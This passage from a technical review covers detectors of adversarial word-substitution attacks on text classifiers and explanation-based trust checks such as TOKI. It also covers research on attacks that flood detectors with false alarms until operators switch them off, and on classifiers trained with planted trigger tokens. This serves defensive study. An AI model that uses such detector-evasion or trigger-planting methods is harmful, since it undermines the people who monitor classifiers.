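The method also needs one pass through the network for every word, or about 208 passes for an average IMDB review. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, and warned that their detector could inspire attacks that don't depend on a few words. The far-boundary attacks that Yin and colleagues used against ADDMU might already be hard for this method to detect. If the wrong class has a large enough lead, hiding any one word may leave the prediction unchanged, although the size of the drop in that lead could still help detection.

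### Measuring how far the representation moves

Tuck and Verma look inside the network instead of at its class scores. Their detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), appeared in August 2025, and the AAAI conference later accepted it. It works in four steps:

1. Average the lists of numbers that the network's last layer computes for the pieces of the text. The result, e, represents the whole text.
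2. Rank the words by the lengths of their gradients, as described in the first section.
3. Mask each of the 20 highest-ranked words separately, and compute the new representation eₖ for each.
4. Pass the importance of each masked word and the resulting movement to a small trained network, which labels the text as ordinary or attacked.

GPS measures the movement by the change in direction:

sₖ = 1 − (e · eₖ) / (‖e‖ ‖eₖ‖)

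The value is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of e unchanged, and 1 if the new direction is at right angles to the old one. In an example from the paper, an attacker changes "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gives 0.028, while masking "awful" in the original gives 0.014. Unlike WDR, GPS keeps the values in the order the words appear, so its detector can use their positions.

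Masking words moved the representations of attacked texts about twice as far, on average, as those of ordinary texts. Tuck and Verma attribute this to the altered words, but their control experiment suggests a broader effect. When they masked 20 words at random, the ratio was 1.88, compared with 1.93 when they chose the words by gradient. The representation of an attacked text therefore seems to be less stable in general, even when the masked word is one the attacker never touched.

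Choosing the right words still improves detection. The table shows the reported accuracy, averaged over three datasets (IMDB, AG News and Yelp) and two classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). It includes two other detectors for comparison. *TextShield* (2023) combines several gradient-based measures of word importance, and a sharpness test measures how steeply the loss can rise around a text. Half of the test texts were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

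| Attack | GPS | GPS with random words | TextShield | Sharpness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 83% | 85% | 85% |

GPS averaged over 85% accuracy, the figure given in the paper's summary, but it fell below 85% in five of the 18 combinations, all with BERT-Attack. Its lowest accuracy was 75.5%. The comparison with TextShield is also uncertain, because Tuck and Verma had to rebuild TextShield from its description.

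How well a detector worked on unseen attacks depended on the attack it was trained on. A detector trained on TextFooler had an F1 score of 0.915 on DeepWordBug and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. One trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, where the sharpness test scored 0.839. A detector that has seen only DeepWordBug's misspellings may not have learned the subtler signs of a substituted word that fits the sentence. An operator who can train on only one attack should therefore choose one that is hard to detect. F1 scores varied less when detectors were transferred between datasets or between the two classifiers, ranging from 0.827 to 0.880.

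With 20 masked words, GPS needs about 21 forward passes and one backward pass, far fewer than WDR needs for a long review. Masking five words gave over 98% of the F1 score that masking 50 gave. However, WDR needs only class scores, while GPS needs gradients, either from the network itself or from a similar one. Both need attacked texts for training.

### Shapley values and cumulative contributions

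Deleting one word at a time can miss the importance of redundant words, as in the earlier review with both "dreadful" and "awful". Shapley values avoid this by averaging the change each word makes when the words are added in every possible order. Suppose either word alone raises the score for "unfavourable" by 2, and both together also raise it by 2. Deletion gives each word an importance of 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever word comes first adds 2 and the other adds 0, so each averages 1.

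Ten words can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so practical tools estimate the averages from a sample of those orders. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a detector on such values from the internal layers of image classifiers. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted the approach to text. They reported better results than earlier detectors on two benchmarks, with few training examples, and found that their detector sometimes worked on a new dataset without retraining.

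A later comparison was much less favourable. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained three detectors on the same mixture of attacks: WDR, the Shapley detector and its own, EDIT. EDIT estimates each word's importance from the network's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, and from their gradients. It then gives summary statistics of these values and of word frequencies to a set of decision trees. The results in the table are averages over four datasets and two classifiers.

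| Detector | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDIT | 89.7% | 13% | 0.09 |
| WDR | 87.0% | 15% | 6.1 |
| Shapley values | 71.9% | 26% | 17.6 |

EDIT's clearest advantage over WDR is speed, since it doesn't have to rerun the classifier for every word. Its lead in accuracy is small, and WDR did better with RoBERTa on IMDB. The comparison may also not have used the best settings for the other detectors. In it, the density detector RDE caught less than 1% of altered texts on SST2, although it did far better on that dataset in Yoo and colleagues' own tests.

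*Con-Detect* uses a cumulative score of how much a text's words contribute to the prediction. This score tends to be higher for attacked texts. The detector needs no attacked texts for training. Unlike the other detectors in this section, it was also tested against attacks made with knowledge of the detector. Across all tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and about 70%. Even in the worst case, the attacker needed twice as many queries and had to change 50% more words. That makes attacks more laborious and perhaps easier for people to notice, but a 70% success rate is still high.

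### Repairing the text

A detector that can identify the altered words can also try to replace them. When a word's importance exceeds a threshold, *TextShield* replaces it with its most frequent synonym. Sabir and colleagues use a search instead of this fixed rule. They first called their whole system IT-DT, but a later version of the paper calls both the system and its detector EDIT.

When the detector flags a text, a second trained model picks out the words that the attacker probably changed. It considers each word's importance, its rarity, any grammatical error it causes, and whether hiding it changes the prediction. EDIT then collects up to ten replacements from each of three sources: a thesaurus, a set of word embeddings and BERT. It chooses the one with the highest sum of

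fall in confidence + similarity of the texts + similarity of the words + frequency of the new word

The first term measures how much the classifier's confidence in its current, suspect prediction falls. EDIT continues until the predicted class changes and the detector no longer flags the text. If EDIT fails, it alerts a human analyst.

Sabir and colleagues report that these repairs restored the correct class for about 90% of the attacked texts that the detector caught. The rate was 96% for DeepWordBug and 85% for BAE, whose replacements fit their context better. Finding the altered words was harder. On IMDB with BERT, the second model missed 37% of them and wrongly picked 26% of the other words. Repair can evidently succeed even when some changes are missed, probably because undoing one or two often reverses the prediction.

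Over all texts and attacks, the system gave the correct class 84% of the time. The paper also reports a figure of 89%, which counts a wrong prediction as a success if the system alerted an analyst, so the extra five points depend on the analyst correcting the label. Processing took about seven seconds per text on average, and up to 26 seconds for long reviews with RoBERTa.

Repair can also give the wrong label to texts that nobody attacked. EDIT treats every flagged text as mislabeled and searches for words that will change the label. Of the ordinary texts that the detector flagged by mistake, only 69% kept their correct label. With a false-positive rate of 13%, about 4% of ordinary texts would end up with a wrong label (0.13 × 0.31), though an analyst might catch some.

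In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) rely entirely on a large language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, and do not calculate word importance. They prompt the model to inspect the characters, words, sentence structure and meaning in turn. The model then decides whether someone has altered the text, writes a cleaned version and explains its changes.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by 2025 standards, using attacks generated with another prompt. The tasks were to classify sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

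| Dataset | Attack success rate, no defence | With ExplainableGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 40.9% |
| RTE | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| QQP | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| IMDB | 38.7% | 30.1% |

A stronger version of the attack, which included examples in its prompt, succeeded 42.9% of the time on the three shorter datasets, and the defence reduced this to 24.3%. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that LLAMOS, another repair method based on a language model, has a stronger reported defence on SST-2. They see the explanations as their contribution. Two annotators rated the explanations for 40 repaired texts, and for 72.5% of the texts at least one annotator said they would trust the defence on similar inputs. The figure was 42.5% when the same prompt was used without step-by-step reasoning. All 40 texts came from successful repairs, so the ratings don't show whether an explanation would alert a reader to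 a failed repair.

In one example from Guan and colleagues, a warm review of a sad film ended by complaining about the last scene and adding, "except for that, I hate the movie". The model correctly changed "hate" to "love", but this was a guess based on the rest of the review. The same reasoning might reverse the meaning of a review whose writer had mixed or confused opinions. They report no results for unattacked texts, and they say the method is too slow for real-time use on large volumes of text.

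### Deliberate false alarms

Attackers can also target the detector itself. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) alters texts so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still predicts the correct class. A moderator who checks such an alarm finds nothing wrong with the label. After enough of these alarms, the moderator may stop trusting the detector or switch it off, which would leave the classifier exposed to ordinary attacks.

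Rusert tried this on three detectors, WDR, FGWS and UAPAD, with four datasets. The share of texts left unflagged fell by an average of 39 points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD, while the classifiers' accuracy rose slightly. For WDR, the share fell by 20 points on the long IMDB reviews but by more than 50 on the two datasets of short reviews, where a single word has more influence. In a small study, three annotators agreed with the detector on 41% of the altered texts, compared with 87% of the unaltered ones.

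Retraining WDR on the new texts helped little. On Rotten Tomatoes, the share it left unflagged rose from between 3% and 11% to between 12% and 16%. A simpler defence that cancels an alarm whenever the classifier's confidence is above a threshold worked better. It relies on the fact that ordinary attacks usually leave confidence low. With FGWS on AG News and a threshold of about 90%, the share of new texts left unflagged rose from 35% to 83%, while the share of genuine PWWS attacks caught fell from 97% to 89%. The gains for WDR were somewhat smaller.

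This defence has a serious gap, which Rusert did not test. The confidence check would cancel most correct alarms about far-boundary attacks. An operator who adopts the defence would gain protection from deliberate false alarms but would be easier to fool with attacks that make the classifier confidently wrong.

### Altered words and irrelevant words

The detectors correctly flagged the texts in that experiment as altered, but Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the classifier still labeled the texts correctly. The opposite case is an unaltered text that the classifier labels correctly by relying on an irrelevant word. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" made many predictions of this kind.

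A detector trained on that classifier would have no basis for flagging them. "Posting" would be important in many of its ordinary training messages, so it would learn to treat this pattern as normal. WDR would receive only the lead that remains when the word is removed, not the word itself. If the whole prediction did depend on one header word, WDR might flag the message, but its designers would count that as a false positive.

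Sabir and colleagues argue that their detector works because importance falls on relevant words in ordinary text and attacks shift it to irrelevant ones. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, however, importance falls on irrelevant words even in ordinary text. The detector can still work in that case, because it only has to learn how the pattern of importance differs between ordinary and attacked texts. It needs no assumption about which words should matter for a class, unlike the trust check, which compares the meaning of the important words with the predicted class.

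## How an explanation-based trust check works and how well it agrees with people

A trust check looks for predictions that are right for irrelevant reasons, like those of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Lam et al., 2024) defines a prediction as trustworthy if it is correct and its reasoning is plausible. In practice, reasoning is plausible if the words the classifier relied on are related in meaning to the predicted class. For example, a correct "sports" label for a news item is trustworthy if it is based on "coach" and "league" but untrustworthy if it is based on "Monday", although both predictions count equally towards accuracy.

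Under this definition a wrong prediction is untrustworthy whatever words it was based on, so the check applies only to correct predictions. A developer therefore needs labelled texts and would normally run the check during testing, before the classifier goes into use. An operator could still run it on new mail, but a pass wouldn't mean that the label is right. A filter might wrongly label a friend's joke about the lottery as spam because of "lottery" and "winner", and the prediction could pass because those words are sensible evidence of spam.

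Software testers use the word "oracle" for any procedure that decides whether a program's output is acceptable. The correct labels serve as the oracle when testing a classifier's accuracy. To check its reasoning, a person has usually had to read and judge each explanation, which is too slow for thousands of predictions. Lam's team and others want to automate that judgement.

### Trust scores that use no explanation

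The name is easy to confuse with an older measure. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a "trust score" that estimates whether a prediction is correct. It compares two distances:

ξ = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Each distance is measured from the new input to the closest training example of that class. Before measuring, the method discards the share of each class's training examples with the fewest close neighbours, because they may be outliers. Suppose a message lies 2 units from the nearest spam and 6 units from the nearest legitimate message. If the classifier predicts spam, the score is 6/2 = 3. If it predicts "not spam", the score is 2/6, or about 0.33, which suggests the classifier may be wrong.

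Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It separated correct predictions from incorrect ones better than the classifier's own confidence did, but in a test on handwritten digits this advantage shrank as the network became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score gave little or no improvement, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. This is because distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions, a problem that could also affect text embeddings.

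This score doesn't use an explanation, so it is unlikely to expose a shortcut. For example, an atheism message with "Posting" in its header is close to the many other atheism messages that share the header, especially if the distances are computed from the classifier's internal representations. The score would be high, and the prediction would be correct.

Several later methods also have "trust" in their names. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's probabilities. *TRUST* (2025) finds a small change to the input that raises the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, then measures how much the direction of the network's internal representation has changed. Neither method examines the reasons for a prediction. *LExT* (2025) does, but it scores explanations that a language model writes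 in sentences, partly by their similarity to an expert's explanation.

### Comparing words with the name of the class

The simplest automated check is TOWER, which Cho and colleagues used to compare explanation words with the name of the predicted class. They chose its settings using classifiers trained on deliberately noisy data, and TOWER detected that predictions became less trustworthy as the noise increased.

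TOWER agreed poorly with people, however. On 328 predictions with human labels, its "untrustworthy" verdicts had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.48. This means that about six of every seven flags were false alarms, and the tool missed about half of the predictions that people considered untrustworthy.

This is probably because the name of a class is a poor summary of its vocabulary. The word "innings" is a good reason to classify a news item as sports, but its embedding may not be especially close to that of "sports". The problem is worse for sentiment, since "gripping" and "tender" are good reasons to classify a film review as positive but have little in common with the word "positive".

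### How TOKI builds its own keywords

TOKI, the method of Lam and colleagues, gives each class a list of keywords in addition to its name. It finds them in the classifier's training texts, in four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the training texts and keep the predictions that are correct.
2. Explain each of these predictions with LIME or another attribution method, and pool the most important words for each class.
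3. Look up the embeddings of the pooled words and cluster them, so that words with similar meanings end up together.
4. Keep the clusters that lie close to the class name. Their words become the keywords.

Clustering lets TOKI accept words that are only indirectly related to the class name. For example, "innings" can become a keyword because it falls into a cluster with "coach", "league" and "match", and the cluster as a whole is close to "sports".

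The pool contains every word the classifier relied on, including shortcuts, so the fourth step has to remove them. For example, "posting" would enter the pool for atheism because it contributed to many correct predictions. It should then fall into a cluster with other words about messages and computers. TOKI drops that cluster because it is far from "atheism".

A distance threshold controls how many words TOKI accepts as keywords. A common distance between two embeddings is one minus their cosine similarity. In Cho and colleagues' example, "Post" is 0.935 from "Atheism" by this measure. Lam and colleagues found that the best threshold was between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the classifier, and chose 0.3. Above 0.6, TOKI accepted every word as a keyword and so tended to judge every prediction trustworthy.

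Embedding models differ in which words they place close together, so TOKI uses six of them and combines their results by vote. The six include BERT, GloVe and FastText. GloVe learns from how often words occur together, and FastText represents each word using short runs of letters, so it can handle misspellings.

### From keywords to a verdict

To check a prediction, TOKI explains it and takes its most important words. A word counts as related if it is close enough in meaning to the keywords of the predicted class, and as unrelated otherwise. TOKI then compares the total importance of the two groups. In simplified notation, with I(w) as the importance of word w:

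margin = Σ I(w) over related words − Σ I(w) over unrelated words

A positive margin means that the prediction passes. A negative one means that TOKI flags it as untrustworthy.

Here are two invented news items that a classifier correctly labels "sports":

| Word | Related to "sports"? | Importance in item A | Importance in item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coach | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| league | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
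| Monday | No | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| said | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Margin** | | **0.50 − 0.43 = 0.07** | **0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05** |

Item A passes and item B fails, although they have the same words and label. They differ only in how heavily the classifier relied on "Monday".

The rule is lenient enough to pass item A, even though "Monday" and "said" account for 46% of the total importance and "Monday" alone outweighs "league". A developer could catch weaker shortcuts by requiring a larger margin, but this would cause more false alarms.

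Some of the human labels used to test TOKI give all the top words equal weight. With these labels, the comparison becomes a count of related and unrelated words. Both items above would have two of each, so the check could not distinguish them.

### Where the human labels came from

To test TOKI, Lam and colleagues needed predictions that people had already judged. Few datasets include such judgments, so the team combined four sources of labels, which measure rather different things.

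The oldest source is a 2018 study by Dong (not the Dong who led the work on ASCC). Crowdworkers saw film reviews or newsgroup messages with the top words of an explanation highlighted, guessed the classifier's answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Lam and colleagues kept only the classifier's correct predictions. They labelled a prediction trustworthy if a worker guessed correctly with a confidence of 4 or 5, and untrustworthy if the worker guessed wrongly with high confidence or correctly with a confidence of 1 or 2. They then gave each prediction the most common label among its workers. This produced 358 labelled predictions, 311 of them trustworthy.

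Two more sources are collections of social media posts. CAMS concerns mental health problems and HateXplain concerns hate speech. People had marked the words or phrases in each post that justify its label, but nobody had judged the classifiers' predictions. Lam and colleagues therefore calculated the labels from the overlap between the two explanations:

explanation precision = top words that people also marked / all top words

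A prediction counts as trustworthy if at least half of the classifier's top words match the human explanation, so a prediction with ten top words needs at least five matches. This rule can be unfair to posts with short human explanations. If people marked only four words, the prediction is labelled untrustworthy even if all four are among the classifier's top ten. By this rule, 62% of the 1,945 predictions from CAMS and 91% of the 3,306 from HateXplain were trustworthy.

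Lam and colleagues made the fourth collection themselves. They sampled 1,000 predictions from six publicly available classifiers for news topics, questions, emotions, and film and product reviews. Three trained participants first guessed the class of each text, then saw the classifier's prediction with its LIME explanation and decided whether to trust it. The participants often rejected a prediction when unrelated words had much higher importance than the rest, which is close to TOKI's rule. The final set has 245 predictions, 19 of them untrustworthy, and includes only texts that both the classifier and the participants labelled correctly.

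### Agreement with the labels

Because trustworthy predictions are so common, accuracy can be high even if a check finds very few of the untrustworthy ones. Two other measures separate the kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that the check passes, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that it flags. The G-mean combines them:

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

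A check that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a G-mean of 0. A check that decides by coin toss has a G-mean of 0.5.

Lam and colleagues compared TOKI with a baseline that flags every prediction with a confidence below 0.9. They also tested a version of TOKI without keywords, which compares the explanation words directly with the class name, as TOWER does. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, specificity and G-mean, in that order.

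| Method | Dong's 2018 study | CAMS | HateXplain | New set of 245 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKI with LIME | 93.0% / 63.8% / 0.789 | 87.8% / 77.5% / 0.854 | 93.3% / 66.1% / 0.797 | 92.2% / 73.7% / 0.831 |
| TOKI with deletion | 88.2% / 39.2% / 0.612 | 73.5% / 86.4% / 0.733 | 85.5% / 53.8% / 0.697 | Not reported |
| TOKI with gradients | 85.3% / 38.7% / 0.587 | 53.9% / 71.9% / 0.599 | 68.4% / 78.5% / 0.550 | Not reported |
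| Confidence baseline | 77.1% / 34.0% / 0.533 | 61.5% / 73.2% / 0.631 | 64.0% / 60.5% / 0.624 | 86.1% / 10.5% / 0.312 |
| TOKI with LIME, no keywords | 30.2% / 91.5% / 0.437 | 42.2% / 55.1% / 0.435 | 10.3% / 98.4% / 0.117 | 40.8% / 47.4% / 0.437 |

With LIME, TOKI had the highest accuracy and G-mean on all four sets. It passed 94% to 97% of the predictions people judged trustworthy, but flagged only 64% to 78% of those they judged untrustworthy. Overall, it agrees with people well above chance.

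The check needs the keywords to work. On HateXplain, the version without them passed only 1.4% of the trustworthy predictions, or about 42 out of 3,002. Its specificity was 98.4% only because it flagged nearly everything. On CAMS, it passed 34% of the trustworthy predictions and 45% of the untrustworthy ones, so it was somewhat more likely to pass a prediction that was untrustworthy. These results suggest that TOWER's many false alarms came from relying on the class name, and that comparing words by meaning can work with a better keyword list.

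It is harder to say how much of TOKI's success depends on LIME. On CAMS and HateXplain, the labels themselves come from comparing the classifier's explanation with the human one. A different explanation method produces different top words, and so different labels. The reported rates show how far the labels moved. If t is the share of predictions labelled trustworthy, then

accuracy = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × specificity

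and so

t = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

For gradients on HateXplain, sensitivity was 0.385, so the share of trustworthy predictions was t = (0.785 − 0.684) / (0.785 − 0.385), or about 25%. With LIME, it was 91%. On CAMS, the share was 62% with LIME, 53% with deletion and 82% with gradients. The versions of TOKI were therefore tested on different mixes of trustworthy and untrustworthy predictions. The gradient version still did badly, because on CAMS it judged about 54% of predictions correctly, while trusting every prediction would have been correct about 82% of the time.

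All of these results are somewhat optimistic because Lam and colleagues picked the distance threshold of 0.3 by comparing G-means on the same benchmark they used to report results. They chose the baseline's confidence threshold of 0.9 the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but both would probably do a little worse on new data.

They also state in the paper's summary that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy" than the confidence baseline, but the accuracy figures do not support this. An accuracy 142% higher would be 2.42 times the baseline's, which is possible only if the baseline is right less than 42% of the time. In the table, the baseline is right between 61.5% and 86.1% of the time, and TOKI's largest relative gain is 46%, on HateXplain. On CAMS, TOKI's accuracy is about 1.43 times the baseline's, so the summary may have reported a ratio as an increase.

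### How many of the flags are right

A more demanding baseline calls every prediction trustworthy, so its accuracy equals the share of trustworthy predictions. One can also use the reported rates for TOKI with LIME to estimate how many predictions it flags and what share of those flags agree with the human labels.

| Label source | Accuracy of passing everything | TOKI's accuracy | TOKI's flags | Flags that are right |
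|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's 2018 study | 86.9% | 93.0% | 38 | 79% |
| CAMS | 62.0% | 87.8% | 644 | 89% |
| HateXplain | 90.8% | 93.3% | 318 | 63% |
| New set of 245 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 28 | 50% |

TOKI is clearly better than doing nothing on CAMS, where more than a third of the predictions are untrustworthy. It scores 2.5 points higher on HateXplain and the same on the new set.

Accuracy is a harsh measure here, though, because a check that never flags anything can score well on it and still be no use to a developer. On the new set, TOKI found about 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions and raised 14 false alarms. A developer who read 28 predictions at random would expect to find two untrustworthy ones. The confidence baseline flagged about 19 predictions, and two of those flags were right. TOKI is much better than random reading or the confidence baseline for deciding which explanations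 a person should read first.

The specificity was 14 out of 19, but with so few cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The new set is the only one in the table for which people looked at complete explanations, including the importance of each word, and said directly whether they trusted the prediction.

The share of correct flags on another classifier depends on how often that classifier relies on irrelevant words. If u is the share of its correct predictions that are untrustworthy, then

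share of flags that are right = specificity × u / [specificity × u + (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − u)]

With the rates from the new set (a specificity of 0.737 and a sensitivity of 0.938), the results are:

| Untrustworthy predictions | Flags per 10,000 predictions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 688 | 11% |
| 5% | 958 | 38% |
| 20% | 1,970 | 75% |

TOKI's flags are most reliable when a classifier relies heavily on a shortcut. When a classifier is mostly sound, most of the flags are wrong, and a developer who reads a few dozen may conclude that the check is broken.

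A developer can use the same calculation to estimate how widespread the problem is. At these rates, TOKI would flag about 6% of the predictions of a classifier that had no untrustworthy ones, so a 6% flag rate is not evidence of a shortcut. A rate of 20% would suggest that about a fifth of the predictions are untrustworthy. These estimates assume that sensitivity and specificity carry over from one classifier to another, which the differences between the sets show is only roughly true.

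### How long a check takes

TOKI is slow with LIME, although Lam and colleagues describe it as lightweight. Labelling one prediction from the transformer classifiers took roughly 100 to 140 seconds on a laptop. Checking 1,000 predictions from CAMS, at 115 seconds each, would take about 32 hours. For the small networks from Dong's study, labelling took about three seconds per prediction.

Generating the explanation takes nearly all of this time, because LIME ran the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of each text. On CAMS, TOKI and its version without keywords differed by only about 0.05 seconds per prediction. A developer who already has LIME explanations can therefore add the word comparison with almost no extra computing time.

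Finding the keywords takes longer still, because TOKI has to explain thousands of training texts first:

| Label source | Training texts explained | Time to find keywords | Time per checked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's 2018 study | 2,509 | 1.4 hours | 3 seconds |
| CAMS | 2,158 | 55 hours | 115 seconds |
| HateXplain | 2,364 | 98 hours | 141 seconds |
| New set of 245 | 12,000 | 313 hours | 98 seconds |

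The 313 hours, or 13 days, cover six classifiers with 2,000 training texts each. Lam and colleagues point out that a developer has to do this only once per classifier. But a team that retrains its spam filter every week would have to repeat it each time, since the new version may rely on different words.

Deletion, a faster explanation method, took 1.5 seconds per HateXplain prediction, about 95 times less than LIME, but the G-mean fell from 0.797 to 0.697. Keyword identification took 1.3 hours instead of 98. For a large test set, a developer could check every prediction with deletion and run LIME only on those it flags. This would still miss the untrustworthy predictions that deletion doesn't flag, which was nearly half of them on HateXplain.

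Another option is to give LIME fewer copies of each text. Fazla and colleagues used 500 when guiding an attack with LIME, and the same number would shorten a trust check to between 10 and 14 seconds. A wrong ranking matters more in a trust check, which bases its verdict directly on the ranking, than in an attack, where the attacker can try another word. Lam and colleagues report results only for 5,000 copies, so the effect of using fewer on agreement with people is unknown.

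## When the explanation misleads the trust check

TOKI's verdict depends on the words in a LIME explanation, so it can go wrong if those words are not the ones the classifier relied on. An explanation can look plausible to a person without being faithful to what the classifier computed, and the reverse. The table shows the four combinations for a news item that a classifier correctly labels "sports":

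| Classifier relied on | Explanation shows | Faithful | Plausible | Trust check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coach" | "coach" | Yes | Yes | Passes, correctly |
| "Monday" | "Monday" | Yes | No | Flags, correctly |
| "coach" | "Monday" | No | No | False alarm |
| "Monday" | "coach" | No | Yes | Passes, and the shortcut stays hidden |

The last row is the most dangerous because a wrong pass gives nobody a reason to look again, while a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of a developer's time.

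TOKI's agreement with people doesn't show how often explanations mislead the trust check, because the labels in its benchmark depended on the explanations too. If LIME had wrongly shown "coach" as a reason for the prediction, people and TOKI would both have approved, and their agreement would have counted as a success. Even a method that ignored the classifier and highlighted typical words for the predicted class could score well. Testing whether explanations are faithful requires classifiers whose real reasons the researchers already know.

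### Shortcuts planted in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such classifiers by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used SST2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic. To each they added 20% more texts, containing artificial tokens that determined the label. They tried three rules:

- **One token:** "#0" means the first class and "#1" the second.
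- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have this meaning only if a certain third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the rules that need two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier had to learn the combination.

The classifiers trained on this mixture were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with planted tokens. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the higher accuracy must have come from the tokens. On ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three rules, so a normal accuracy test would hardly have revealed them.

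Bastings and colleagues then checked whether each method ranked the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens, counting the top word for the one-token rule and the top two for the others. All results are for BERT. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one.

| Method | SST2, one token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, in context | Toxicity, in context |
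|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 100% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| Gradient, average of its numbers | 41% | 42% | 41% | 38% | 45% |
| Integrated gradients, masked text as the blank | 71% | 71% | 99% | 62% | 50% |
| LIME, 100 copies | 89% | 71% | 91% | 62% | 54% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 98% | 77% | 99% | 77% | 59% |

With enough copies, LIME almost always found a single token, which is encouraging for shortcuts like "Posting". It did worse on combinations of tokens, although finding one of the two might be enough for a trust check to flag the prediction. Real shortcuts can also be combinations. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

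The results depended heavily on small settings. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each word's list of numbers to one score. Gradient length was the best method for BERT, but with an LSTM it found the single token in only 37% of the toxicity texts. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding found the token every time with the LSTM, but in only 29% to 59% of texts with BERT.

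LIME's score depended on how it hid words. On SST2 with the in-context rule, it scored 88% when it replaced words with the unknown-word marker and 62% with BERT's mask marker. Deleting the words was worse on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies raised the one-token result on toxicity from 67% to 98%, but going to 3,000 changed little. By this measure, TOKI could probably use 1,000 copies instead of 5,000 and save most of its computing time.

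The errors of the explanation add to those of the trust check. On the new set of 245 predictions, TOKI flagged 73.7% of the untrustworthy ones and 6.2% of the trustworthy ones. Suppose LIME shows the shortcut in 70% of the predictions that rely on it and sensible words in the other 30%. TOKI would then flag

0.70 × 0.737 + 0.30 × 0.062 ≈ 0.53

or about 53% of them. This is an illustration, not a measured rate. The planted rules are also simpler than many real shortcuts, and Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once.

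### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of each dataset. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

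Four gradient-based methods could usually highlight the tag when it was in the picture, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each explanation's similarity to an ideal one that marks only the tag, with a maximum score of 1. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 on networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

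When a picture lacks the tag, an explanation cannot highlight it. For three of the four methods, the explanations from the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 on these pictures. Adebayo and colleagues treat values up to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the explanations did differ. But a developer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and would probably not know what the difference meant.

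They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For the faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. When participants knew about possible shortcuts, the median stayed at 3 with two of the methods and fell to 2 with the third, which measures reliance on concepts that a person has chosen beforehand.

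A reply from the same year suggests that explanations contain clues that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with each planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained another model to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. On simple drawings of shapes, this model was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps from networks it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from many networks with the same planted shortcut, so it couldn't have been used to find an unknown shortcut.

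A trust check compares every important word with the class, so, unlike in the rating study, nobody has to guess the shortcut first. The shortcut still has to appear in the texts being checked, which is likely when they come from the same source as the training data, and it has to be a word. Message length and sentence style are shortcuts more like the blurred background, and a list of important words may not show them.

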